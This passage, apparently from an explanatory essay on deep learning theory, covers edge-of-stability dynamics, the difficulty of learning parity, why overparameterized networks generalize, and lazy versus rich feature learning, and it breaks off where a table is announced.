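A small enough learning rate avoids the limit but makes training slow. In one comparison, training took 3,700 steps at a stable rate and 1,000 at a larger one. For a standard image network, the sharpness under infinitely small steps rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,228, so a stable run would need a learning rate below 0.0009.

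Nobody has explained why the sharpness rises. Cohen and colleagues found that it rises less in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks, and that with cross-entropy loss it usually drops near the end of training. It does not rise at all in the infinitely wide networks used in the convergence proofs, which is one reason those proofs describe ordinary training badly.

In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) asked whether the optimizer causes the rise in sharpness. They trained a small network on images with ten versions of SGD and momentum over a wide range of learning rates. After they adjusted for the kinds of momentum that multiply the step size, the loss and sharpness curves almost coincided until each run neared its own stability limit. The rise therefore comes from the network and its task, and the optimizer determines where it stops. Lee and Lee also found that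 sharpness fell at the lowest learning rates, and concluded that the rise is not universal. But every run had 200,000 steps, so the runs with the lowest learning rates covered only the beginning of the path, where Cohen and colleagues had also seen a brief dip.

### Why the run does not blow up

The calculation with $S = 25$ treats the curvature as fixed, but in a network it changes from place to place. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, showed that this difference rescues the run. Suppose the parameters are a distance $x$ from the valley floor $\bar w$ in the steepest direction $u$. The gradient there is approximately

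$$\nabla L(\bar w + xu) \approx \nabla L(\bar w) + x\,S\,u + \tfrac{1}{2}x^2\,\nabla S$$

The first term is the gradient on the valley floor, which drives the ordinary progress of training. The second pushes back towards the floor and causes the overshooting. It changes sign whenever $x$ does, so it nearly cancels over two steps. The last term comes from the third derivatives of the loss, which the classical analysis leaves out. It contains $\nabla S$, the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest, and it never cancels because $x^2$ is positive on both sides of the valley. Every step therefore includes a small move towards lower sharpness, and this move grows with the square of the swing.

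The sharpness and the swings then rise and fall in a cycle. When the sharpness rises past $2/\eta$, the swings grow. The larger swings push the parameters to a less steep part of the valley, and the sharpness drops below the limit. The swings then die down, and the sharpness begins to rise again. Damian and colleagues point out that the equations for this cycle are those of predators and prey, with the swings as the predators.

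The two-weight network goes through this cycle once. Its weights start at 2.3 and 0.7, beside a stretch of valley floor with a sharpness of about 23, and the learning rate is 0.1. The output is 3.22 and the target is 3, so the loss is only 0.024. The next outputs are 2.72, 3.35, 2.55 and 3.54, and by the ninth step the loss has risen to 0.74. These swings also move the weights along the valley to where it is less steep. The weights settle near 1.95 and 0.77, where the sharpness is 17.6 and the loss is practically zero. Nothing in this small network makes the sharpness rise again, so there is no second cycle. *Product-Stability* (2026) proves convergence from such slightly-too-steep starting points for a class of losses that depend only on the product of two parameters.

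For general networks, Damian and colleagues proved that gradient descent stays close to the path of a procedure that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below $2/\eta$. The proof assumes that the sharpness would otherwise keep rising and that only one direction is unstable at a time. The second assumption often fails in real networks, where several directions reach the limit together.

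Litman uses a more general argument. If a step has length $d$, and $r$ is a weighted average of the curvature along it, the loss changes by exactly

$$-\frac{d^2}{2\eta}\,(2 - \eta r)$$

Adding this up over a whole run gives the total fall in loss, which is limited because the loss cannot go below zero. If the sum of $d^2$ grows without bound while the loss stays bounded, the average of the curvature $r$, weighted by $d^2$, must approach $2/\eta$. This holds from any starting point and with any number of unstable directions. But the theorem does not show that the steps will stay large, and its condition fails when a run settles on a valley floor and takes ever smaller steps.

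### The central flow and its rivals

The jumps at the edge of stability are hard to predict one by one, and with several unstable directions they are often chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore describe only the average path, which they call the central flow. Averaging the expansion above over the swings removes the second term and leaves

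$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$. When the sharpness is below the limit, $\sigma^2$ is zero and the path simply follows the gradient. At the limit, $\sigma^2$ takes the one value that keeps the sharpness constant. In effect, the flow removes from the gradient whatever part would raise the sharpness and follows the rest.

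This accounts for the uneven loss curves. The loss only falls along the central flow, but the swings add to it, by $\sigma^2/\eta$ on average when there is one unstable direction. Training can also get stuck in a mild way when the loss can fall further only by entering a steeper region. The flow then stops until someone lowers the learning rate.

The derivation is not rigorous. It assumes that the swings are much faster than everything else, and it relies on experiments, not proof, for the claim that the sharpness stays at the limit. Cohen (2026), in *How Does Gradient Descent Work?*, marks these steps as "Not rigorous!" on the slides of a talk. The derivation is supported by how closely its predictions match real training runs on several kinds of network, in the positions of the parameters as well as in the loss.

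Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, identifies a setting in which the central flow should be exact. The loss is a steep valley plus a gentle slope of relative size $\varepsilon$ along its floor. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the motion separates into three timescales. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.0001, each jump from side to side takes one step, a cycle of rising and falling sharpness takes on the order of 100, and the drift along the valley takes on the order of 10,000. Berthier's method also explains why, as experiments had repeatedly shown, the cycles fade away with one direction at the limit but persist with two or more. In general, no constant pattern of swings can hold several curvatures at the limit at once.

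Berthier's derivation is formal and does not bound the errors, and he gives a toy example where the prediction fails. If nothing pushes the parameters sideways, the swings shrink to almost nothing while the valley is shallow. The sharpness then rises far past the limit before the swings have grown back, and the correction is so large that the run diverges. In real training, batch noise and rounding errors probably always supply the necessary push.

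Two other models follow the swings themselves. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) treats two successive positions as the ends of a rod that moves and changes length. Its model was more accurate than the central flow on one of three small networks and somewhat less accurate on the other two, in comparisons that began only after the turbulent arrival at the edge. *Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) uses separate equations for the centre, direction and size of the swings. Because the swings take time to grow, this model reproduces the overshoot in sharpness and the loss spike when a run first reaches the limit, both of which the central flow smooths away. In Marion's tests, finer steps for the centre or slightly larger initial swings reduced the spikes. Marion suggests both as remedies for large training runs, but the networks tested were small, and it is unclear whether the sudden jumps in a run like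 K2-Horizon's have this cause.

The models now look like versions of one theory. In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) derive the central flow and a corrected rod flow from the function that Litman used, and show that the central flow is the rod flow averaged over the cycles. In a test with two unstable directions, averaging over 250 steps reduced the mismatch between the flows from 0.69 to 0.06, where values near one mean very different patterns. Regis and Chewi also extend both models to Adam and AdamW. For these optimizers, curvature is measured relative to Adam's step sizes, and with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ the curvature limit is $38/\eta$ instead of $2/\eta$.

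Most of these tests used full-batch training on small sets of images, which is very different from pretraining a language model. With small batches, noise makes the parameters fluctuate even when the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, and the same third-order term turns these fluctuations into pressure towards lower sharpness. The sharpness therefore settles somewhere below $2/\eta$, as Cohen notes in his talk, and there is no full theory of this case yet.

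### A task with no useful slope

Saddles with an exit, connected valleys and self-stabilization all help when training has a slope to follow, but some tasks have almost none. The standard example is parity. An input is a list of $n$ numbers, each either 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the numbers at certain secret positions, which the network has to discover.

School algebra can find the secret positions. Each example gives one linear equation about them, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and with 30 positions, about 40 examples are nearly always enough to solve the equations. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah tried to learn parities by gradient descent instead. Their networks succeeded on short inputs, but at 30 positions they did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

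The slope usually depends very little on which parity is the secret. With squared-error loss, the slope for a parameter is the average of the error times the output's own slope for that parameter. The only part that depends on the secret is the average of the correct answer times that output slope, which measures how well the two match. There are $2^n$ possible parities, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of the matches with all $2^n$ parities therefore add up to no more than the mean square of the output slope. This means that any network's match with a typical parity is at most about $1/\sqrt{2^n}$ of the size of the output slope.

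At 30 positions, the signal is one part in 33,000. Batch noise shrinks slowly as the batch grows, so a batch would need about a billion examples for the signal to match the noise. The loss landscape is almost exactly the same whichever positions are secret, and training wanders across a nearly flat region.

Computer scientists had met the same obstacle earlier. In 1993 Michael Kearns studied learners that never see individual examples and can only request approximate averages over the data, which he called making statistical queries. He proved that no such learner can find parities efficiently. A gradient on a large batch is an average of this kind, so the limit applies whatever the network's architecture or size. But it doesn't cover every use of gradients. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues proved in 2021 that with small batches, very precise arithmetic and a specially constructed network, gradient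 descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including one that finds parities by algebra, though ordinary networks do not do this.

When only a few positions matter, the signal is weak but usable. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Boaz Barak and colleagues tested cases such as 3 secret positions out of 50. Many standard networks succeeded, after a number of steps that grew roughly like $n$ raised to a power proportional to $k$, where $n$ is the number of positions and $k$ is the number of secret ones. Before training, whether a unit is switched on depends slightly on every input, so it is also very faintly correlated with the product of any two inputs and much more faintly with the product of any four. With three secret positions, the slope for a weight on a secret input depends on a product of two inputs, and the slope for any other weight depends on a product of four.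 For 50 inputs, the sizes of these slopes are very roughly 1/50 and 1/2,500. The weights on secret inputs therefore grow faster from the start, although the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly.

In 2024 Yiwen Kou and colleagues proved that a variant of gradient descent that uses only the signs of the slopes learns sparse parities with total work of about $n^k$, where $k$ is the number of secret positions out of $n$. This is close to the known minimum for statistical query methods, so there is little room to do better. The total work is about 125,000 for 3 secret positions out of 50, and about $10^{17}$ for 10 out of 50.

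### What makes a task learnable by small steps

The number of inputs involved is not the deciding factor. Compare the product $x_1x_2x_3$ with the sum

$$x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

The functions $x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$ depend on the same three inputs, but the sum is correlated with $x_1$ alone, so the slope for the weights on $x_1$ is large from the first step. Once units in the network respond strongly to $x_1$, the term $x_1x_2$ produces a large slope for the weights on $x_2$, and the term $x_1x_2x_3$ then does the same for $x_3$. Emmanuel Abbe, Enric Boix-Adserà and Theodor Misiakiewicz showed in 2022 that two-layer networks learn functions with this staircase structure from a number of examples proportional to $n$, the total number of inputs, while the product alone needs about $n^2$.

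The following year they proposed a general measure called the leap, the largest number of new inputs a learner must discover at once. They conjectured that training time depends on the leap, and proved it for a restricted class of functions and a modified form of SGD. In their analysis, training moves from one saddle to the next and stays near each until it finds the next group of inputs. The size of the leap determines how long it stays.

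A task suits gradient descent, even if the final function is very complicated, when partial solutions lower the loss enough to be detected despite batch noise and each one makes the next easier to detect. Natural text seems to have a lot of this structure, since knowing which words are common helps to predict the next word, and knowing which words follow which helps more. A good cipher is designed to have none, so a key that is nearly right still decrypts to nonsense.

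The structure can also come from the training data instead of the function. If the data for a parity problem include the running product after each secret position, each intermediate answer depends only on the previous one and one new input. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that a simple transformer can learn parity in a single gradient step if its loss includes these intermediate answers and it is given the correct earlier ones at each stage. They also proved that without the intermediate answers, any method that computes gradients with limited precision needs a very large number of steps.

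## Why a model that fits its data also works on new data

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested how easily a network can reach a low loss by memorizing its examples. They trained ordinary image networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, and then trained the same networks on the same photographs with random labels, so that a frog might be labeled a truck. The random labels had no connection to what the photographs showed, so a network could fit them only by memorizing them.

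The table shows accuracy in percent, with the usual safeguards against overfitting switched off. Guessing scores 10.

| Network | Parameters | True labels, training | True labels, test | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1.65 million | 100 | 85.8 | 100 | 9.8 |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100 | 76.1 | 99.8 | 9.9 |
| Plain three-layer network | 1.74 million | 100 | 52.4 | 100 | 10.5 |

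The networks took only a little longer to memorize random labels than to learn the real categories, with the same settings. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels. The networks could also fit images of random noise. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network needs only $2n + d$ parameters to reproduce any labels on $n$ examples with $d$ input numbers each. For CIFAR-10 that is about 103,000 parameters, far fewer than any network in the table has.

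This is a problem for classical learning theory, which guarantees good test results when a model too limited to fit noise fits real data, since it is unlikely to have done so by luck. These networks can fit noise, so the theory guarantees nothing about their test results. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that we can't restore the guarantee by assuming that training confines the networks to a small set of simple functions, because they would then have made many errors on the random labels.

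Safeguards against overfitting explain only a small part of why these networks work on new data. Inception reached 85.8% test accuracy without weight decay or randomly cropped training images, and 89.1% with both. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still fit all of them, and test accuracy fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. The networks evidently learned whatever pattern remained and memorized the random labels.

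The same network with the same optimizer generalizes in one case but not in the other, so the explanation has to involve the data as well as the model. It also has to account for why the three networks in the table differ so much on the test, even though they are similar in size and all have perfect training scores.

### Double descent

Adding parameters can make predictions worse and then better again, as a weighted sum of thermometer readings can show. On two training days the true temperatures are 10 and 12 degrees. Thermometer A reads 10 and 10, B reads 10 and 11, and C reads 8 and 13. On a new day the true temperature is 10, and A, B and C read 11, 9 and 10.

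| Thermometers used | Weights | Error on the training days | Prediction for the new day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.1 | 1 degree on each | 12.1 |
| A and B | −1 and 2 | none | 7 |
| A, B and C | 0.37, 0.37 and 0.33 | none | 10.6 |

With two weights and two training days, only one choice of weights fits the data perfectly, and it has to exaggerate a small difference between thermometers A and B to do so. With three weights, infinitely many choices fit perfectly. The table shows the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is close to a plain average of the three thermometers.

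In the pattern researchers call double descent, test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak near the size at which the model can just fit its training data, and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues made it widely known in 2019, but Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it to work by Manfred Opper and others in 1989.

The weights −1, 2 and 0 also fit both training days perfectly, and they still predict 7 degrees. Extra parameters therefore help only if something makes training more likely to find the better fits. The two main candidates are the optimizer and the way parameters translate into functions.

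### What gradient descent prefers

Suppose a model has two weights and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Its only training example has both inputs equal to 1 and a target of 2, so any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fit it perfectly. Weights of 1 and 1 fit, and so do weights of 100 and −98, but the two models can make very different predictions on new data. If the second input rises from 1 to 1.1, the first model predicts 2.1 and the second predicts −7.8.

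Both slopes equal the output minus 2, so every step changes both weights by the same amount. Starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.25, the weights go to 0.5 and 0.5, then 0.75 and 0.75, and converge on 1 and 1. They can never reach 100 and −98, because the difference between them stays at zero. A run would reach those values only if the first weight started 198 above the second, for example at 99 and −99.

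The same holds for any linear model with a squared-error loss. Each step adds multiples of the training inputs to the weights, so gradient descent ends at the perfect fit closest to where it started. If the weights start at zero, that is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Zhang and colleagues suggested this as a clue to how larger networks generalize. The three-thermometer weights in the table were chosen by the same criterion, so plain gradient descent from zero would find them even though nothing in the loss favors small weights.

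A preference like this, which comes from the training method and not from the loss, is called an implicit bias, and it depends on the optimizer. Suppose the inputs in the example are 1 and 2 instead of 1 and 1. The slope for the second weight is then always twice the slope for the first, and gradient descent from zero ends at 0.4 and 0.8. Adam removes the difference in scale, so both weights move equally and end at about 0.67. Both solutions fit the example, but they give different outputs for almost every other input.

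Mathematicians have worked out the bias in some richer cases:

- Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that when a straight boundary can separate two groups of examples, gradient descent on cross-entropy tends towards the boundary with the maximum margin, the one farthest from the nearest examples. The loss never quite reaches zero, so the weights keep growing after every example is on the correct side. As they grow, the examples nearest the boundary come to supply almost all of the slope, and the boundary turns away from them.
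- Suriya Gunasekar, Sanjeev Arora and others studied linear networks that fill in a table of numbers from partial information. Training from small weights favours tables of low rank, which are sums of only a few simple patterns. Near zero, the slope for each layer is proportional to the weights of the others, as in the two-weight network, so strong patterns grow early while weak ones hardly start.

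No comparable result exists for ordinary deep networks. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), a survey, reports a widespread belief that such a bias explains generalization, but describes the theory of generalization as still limited.

The drift to less sharp regions at the edge of stability is another implicit bias. Wilson gives reasons why it might help, including that flatter solutions are easier to compress. But low sharpness can't be the whole explanation. The perfect solutions of the earlier two-weight network differ widely in sharpness, yet they all multiply the input by 1.5, so they do equally well on any data.

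### Simple functions take up more room

The other explanation is the volume hypothesis. Many settings of a network's parameters give the same function, and simple functions have vastly more settings than complicated ones. If most of the settings that fit the data give simple functions, almost any optimizer that finds a fit will probably find one that also works on new data.

In a network whose weights can only be −1, 0 or 1, we can count the settings of the weights that compute a given function. Suppose the network has ten inputs, one hidden layer of ten units and one output, which makes 110 weights, and that two hidden units are enough to compute the right function. The 20 weights into those two units must have particular values, and so must the ten weights leading to the output. Eight of those ten must be zero so that the other hidden units have no effect. The remaining 80 weights can then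 have any values, which gives $3^{80}$, or about $10^{38}$, settings. A function that needs all ten units, with every weight at a particular value, has only about 3.6 million settings, one for each order of the units.

Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, studied the bias toward simple functions in small networks with yes-or-no inputs. Under random weights, the probability of a function fell roughly as $2^{-aK}$, where $K$ is the function's complexity in bits and $a$ depends on how large the random weights are. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of possible functions. When $a = 1$, it also halves the probability of each one, so complicated functions don't dominate even though there are more of them. With larger random weights, $a$ fell below 1, complicated functions dominated, and the networks generalized poorly. This is good evidence that the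 bias matters, because generalization got worse when the bias was weaker.

A function that is simple to a person can count as complex here. In one of Mingard's models, a function's complexity is the length of the shortest list of alternatives that describes it, where each alternative is a combination of input conditions. Parity, the product of the inputs, takes one line of code, but its shortest list for 30 inputs has over 500 million entries.

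### From volume to a guarantee

The volume argument also leads to a bound on the error. Imagine the crudest possible training method, which draws random weights until a network happens to fit all the examples. Researchers call this guess-and-check. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, outline the reasoning, which several groups had developed in 2024:

1. Let $p$ be the probability that a random draw computes the right function. Such a draw always fits the data, so guess-and-check stops after at most about $1/p$ draws on average.
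2. A function that is wrong on a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs fits $n$ random examples with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}$.
3. The chance that a function this bad turns up and passes before the search ends is therefore at most $e^{-\varepsilon n}/p$. To make it small, $n$ has to exceed $\ln(1/p)/\varepsilon$ by a modest margin.

In the network with 110 weights, 30 are fixed, so $p$ is at least $3^{-30}$, or one in 200 trillion. A function that is wrong on 5% of inputs gets all 750 examples right with a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-17}$. The chance of ending with a function that bad is therefore at most about 0.4%, however many free weights the network has.

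With real-valued weights the count breaks down, because a weight is exactly zero with probability zero. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) solved this by counting small neighbourhoods of weights around each solution, which works as long as the small network tolerates slight changes in its weights. They considered a random choice among all the weight settings that fit the data in a network of width $W$ and depth $D$. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ can explain the data, the error of the randomly chosen one is, up to constant and logarithmic factors, at most

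$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n}$$

For a small network of width 10 and depth 3 and a large one of width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about nine million weights. So the theorem can cover networks with many more parameters than examples, though the neglected factors would raise the numerator considerably. The theorem does not explain why wider networks often do better, because the bound gets worse as $W$ grows.

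Madhow and Wang also allow some of the labels to be wrong, as in Zhang's partly random data. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the labels is wrong and the data set is large enough, their bound on the error rate is roughly $W\epsilon$. With a width $W$ of 1,000 and 1% wrong labels, the bound is 10. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for most practical networks. It does prove that, in principle, a network can fit wrong labels and still work on new data.

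### Is the puzzle special to neural networks?

Wilson thinks that the whole mystery is overstated, because older theory already covers it. His main example is a bound that depends on how far one can compress the trained model. With probability $1 - \delta$, the error on new data is at most

$$\text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $C$ is roughly the size of the compressed model in bits. Take a classifier with no errors on 50,000 training images that compresses to 1,000 bytes. With 95% probability, its true error is below 24%. A model that has memorized 50,000 random labels from ten categories can't be that small, because the labels alone take about 166,000 bits. The bound is then above 100% and guarantees nothing. The formula therefore separates learning from memorizing, which measures of a network's capacity cannot do. For one real network with millions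 of parameters, Wilson reports a guaranteed CIFAR-10 error of at most 16.6%.

Wilson also reproduces the puzzling behaviour without neural networks. When the fitting procedure penalizes high powers of $x$ more than low ones, a polynomial with 150 powers fits both smooth data and pure noise, and it predicts sensibly on the smooth data. A Gaussian process, an older statistical method, shows the same pattern as Zhang's experiment with partly random labels. In general, he recommends using models that can express almost anything but have a mild built-in preference for simple solutions.

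This argument is convincing but incomplete. The random-labels result refutes the idea that a flexible model must generalize badly, which was also wrong for polynomials. But the bound applies to a model that has already been trained and compressed, so it does not explain why training produces a model that compresses so well. The person fitting the polynomial wrote the preference for low powers into the loss. In a network, the preference has to come from somewhere else, and Wilson says it is an open question why larger networks seem to have a stronger one.

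### Guess-and-check against gradient descent

To find out whether the optimizer matters, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, ran guess-and-check, which draws parameters at random until the network fits the training examples. They kept the task tiny because the number of draws needed grows very rapidly with the number of examples. The network had over 10,000 parameters and learned to tell two kinds of image apart using between 2 and 32 examples. Networks of this size can label the training images perfectly and still get all 10,000 test images wrong, according to *Loss landscape is all you need*, the slides for a talk on the work.

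When Chiang's team compared networks with similar training loss, the randomly drawn ones did about as well on the test as those trained with SGD. According to the slides, SGD would look much better if the comparison ignored training loss, because random draws mostly produce solutions with higher loss. On larger tasks, the team tried search methods that improve step by step without gradients. These also did about as well as SGD, but the team did not count this as direct support for the volume hypothesis, because such searches are not random draws.

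Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a flaw in the comparison. Chiang's SGD runs started from unusually large weights, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. These weights produce huge outputs, so the cross-entropy and its slopes are almost zero once every example is on the correct side. SGD then stops with the boundary still close to some of the examples. Random draws don't have this problem, because rescaling a layer does not change which class the network predicts.

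With 16 training examples of the handwritten digits 0 and 7 and 2,000 networks per method, SGD starting from the large weights averaged 83.6% test accuracy, and guess-and-check averaged 82.8%. SGD starting from weights of a standard scale averaged 96.3%. SGD also nearly always improved networks that guess-and-check had already found. This improvement is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the volume hypothesis, because the improved networks must occupy only a small part of the space of perfect fits.

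Both methods still did far better than the 50% expected by chance, so most of the gain over chance in this task came from the architecture and a smaller part from the optimizer. Width helped SGD but made little difference to guess-and-check. Extra depth made guess-and-check worse and either hurt SGD or left it unchanged. The experiments had at most 32 examples, and Peleg and Hein don't extend their conclusion about depth to larger data sets.

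Pakman and colleagues studied networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either −1 or 1, that sort images of handwritten digits or clothing into ten categories. Guess-and-check would take far too long for networks this large, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm from statistical physics. It takes a random walk through the possible networks, flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It avoids combinations it has visited often, so it also reaches the rare networks that fit every training example. The longest run took 645 hours. The table gives test accuracy in percent for the basic network, where "typical" means the most common accuracy among all networks that fit the training set.

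| Images | Training examples | Typical fitting network | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

The advantage of gradient methods shrinks as the training set grows. With 30 examples, the networks that fit the data vary widely, and gradient descent finds unusually good ones. More examples rule out more of the bad fits, until a typical fit is fairly good too. Pakman's team uses this to reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used larger training sets and found typical solutions to be as good as SGD's, or better. The gap narrows mostly between 30 and 300 examples, and in a few cases, such as SGD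 on clothing, it widens slightly between 300 and 600. With 600 digits, full-batch gradient descent is still 13.5 points ahead. Networks with two-valued weights are also rather different from ordinary ones.

### Width and depth

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) proved that whether a network needs gradient descent to work on new data can depend on the network's shape. They studied networks that reconstruct a table of numbers from weighted sums of its entries, building the table as a product of layers. In the experiments, the network received 15 sums from a five-by-five table that consisted of a single pattern.

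As the network gets wider, guess-and-check becomes no better than ignoring the data. The entries of the table that a very wide random network produces behave like independent random numbers, so fitting the known sums gives no information about the rest of the table. But gradient descent from small weights provably recovers the table in a two-layer linear network of any width, given suitable measurements. Together, these results were the first proof that gradient descent can be necessary for generalization.

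Depth has the opposite effect. When a random network multiplies many layers together, the strongest pattern outgrows the others, so the product comes close to a single pattern. The true table also consists of a single pattern, which makes it easy to complete. For example, if the first row is 1 and 2 and the second row starts with 3, the missing number must be 6. Alexander and colleagues proved that guess-and-check approaches perfect generalization as the depth grows.

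Depth can only help if the functions it favours suit the task, so this result need not contradict Peleg and Hein, who found that depth hurt. Here the task was designed to suit the single-pattern tables that depth favours. The proof for depth also assumes linear layers and rescaled weights, and the proof for width assumes that the required accuracy of the fit stays fixed as the network grows.

These researchers all agree that the number of parameters poorly predicts how well a network generalizes, and that a network generalizes when the functions it favours resemble the function that produced the data. They disagree about how much of this preference comes from the optimizer. Wilson considers the optimizer's bias helpful but unnecessary. The experiments support him to the extent that networks chosen at random from those that fit the training data do much better than chance on new data, but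 on small data sets networks trained by gradient descent do much better still.

Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, split the error on new data into three parts: how well the training examples cover the possible inputs, how well the network fits those examples, and how much its output varies between them. The third part depends on both the architecture and the training. It can keep shrinking after the network fits the examples well, so a network may start to generalize long after it has memorized its training data.

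### Language models that see most text once

The models in the experiments above all fit their training data perfectly, but a language model in pretraining does not come close. The largest K2-Horizon model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, and its final loss of 0.98 corresponds to 1.4 bits per token. Reconstructing the training text exactly would therefore take roughly 2.7 terabytes of corrections to the model's predictions. At 16 bits each, the parameters take up about 0.76 terabytes, so the model has no room to store all the corrections.

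A model that sees each passage once always computes its loss on text it hasn't trained on yet, so the training loss also measures how well the model predicts new text. On average, the slope from a fresh batch equals the slope of the loss on all text of that kind. A step that lowers the loss on average therefore lowers it on new text too. Generalization in the narrow sense, to new text like the training text, follows almost directly. Text that recurs many times is an exception, and models memorize some of it.

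The small-classifier results therefore shouldn't be read as an explanation of why pretraining works on new text. They may still help explain which function the model learns, because even trillions of tokens don't determine its outputs on many inputs, including kinds of text absent from the training data. The evidence for this is thinner. Wilson reports that compression bounds give meaningful guarantees for language models, and that larger models get better guarantees. He also cites a 2024 study by Micah Goldblum and colleagues in which larger language models had a stronger bias toward simple sequences.

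Fine-tuning raises the same puzzle, because developers may adjust billions of parameters using only thousands of examples. Many very different settings would fit those examples, as in the two-weight model, whose weights only had to add up to 2. In that model, gradient descent found the fit nearest to its starting point. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model instead of zero, so if the linear case is any guide, training will tend to find a solution that keeps most of what the model could already do.

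## How features and algorithms form inside a network

Loss and test accuracy depend only on a network's outputs, and two networks with the same outputs can compute them in very different ways. Researchers describe the inside of a network in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network has learned to represent internally, such as whether a word is plural. A circuit is a group of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation.

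The absolute-value network contains both. One hidden unit represents how far the input is above zero, the other represents how far it is below, and the output layer completes the circuit by adding the two. A person chose those weights, whereas gradient descent has to start from random weights and find ones like them. Under some conditions, it fits the training data while hardly changing the features.

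### Lazy and rich training

Suppose the two-weight network gains a second hidden unit with weights of its own, and a fixed number $\alpha$ multiplies the output:

$$f = \alpha\,(v_1 w_1 + v_2 w_2)\,x$$

Three of the weights start at 1 and $v_2$ starts at −1, so the units cancel and the output is zero. The input is 2 and the target is 3, as before, so training has to bring the sum in brackets from 0 to $1.5/\alpha$.

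If $\alpha$ is 30, the sum only has to reach 0.05, so gradient descent with small steps changes each weight by about 1%, and both units respond to the input almost exactly as they did at the start. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, the sum has to reach 15. The first unit's weights grow to about 3.9, and the second unit's shrink to about a quarter of their original size. Both runs end with an output of 3, but only the run with the small multiplier substantially changes how the hidden units respond to the input.

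In 2019, Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues called training "lazy" when the weights barely move, and researchers call the opposite case "rich." The convergence proofs for extremely wide networks apply to lazy training, in which the network behaves like a linear model built on its initial random features.

Simon and colleagues reran an experiment by Chizat that shows the difference. A fixed teacher network with three hidden units supplied the correct answers, and a student network with 200 hidden units learned to match them. The inputs were points in a plane, so each hidden unit responded most to one direction. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grew a great deal and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also fell, but the student's units kept their random initial directions.

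Whether training is lazy or learns features depends on how far the weights have to move compared with their starting size. Large starting weights make training lazier, much as a large multiplier on the network's output does. Under the usual starting scale, training also becomes lazy as the layers get wider, because each unit has to contribute less of the change. Dividing the output layer by the width instead of its square root forces the weights to move further, so that even extremely wide networks learn features. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (Yarotsky, Golikov and Gusev, 2026) classified the training regimes of a family of models that build a table of numbers from products of weights. The regime depended on how the starting scale, the model and the target grew together, and there was no lazy limit when the factors in each product shared their weights.

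Lazy networks can fit their data, but they often need many more examples than networks that learn features. In the staircase task, for instance, learning one term makes the next easier only if the units can change.

### Why strong patterns come first

Rich training often proceeds in stages. The clearest case is the deep linear network, a stack of layers without the nonlinear step. Andrew Saxe and colleagues solved its training exactly in 2014. The table that links inputs to correct outputs splits into patterns of different strengths, like the tables of slopes that Muon works on. They showed that gradient descent learns these patterns one after another, starting with the strongest.

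The cause is the multiplication of layers. In a two-layer network, a pattern's current strength $a$ is the product of a weight in one layer and a weight in the other. The slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so if the two are equal, a pattern with target strength $s$ grows at the speed

$$\frac{da}{dt} = 2a\,(s - a)$$

When $a$ is tiny, it changes slowly, however large the remaining error. With a single layer, the speed of this change is $s - a$. The table shows a strong pattern ($s = 3$) and a weak one ($s = 1$), with a learning rate of 0.001. In the two-layer network, both patterns start at a strength of 0.001.

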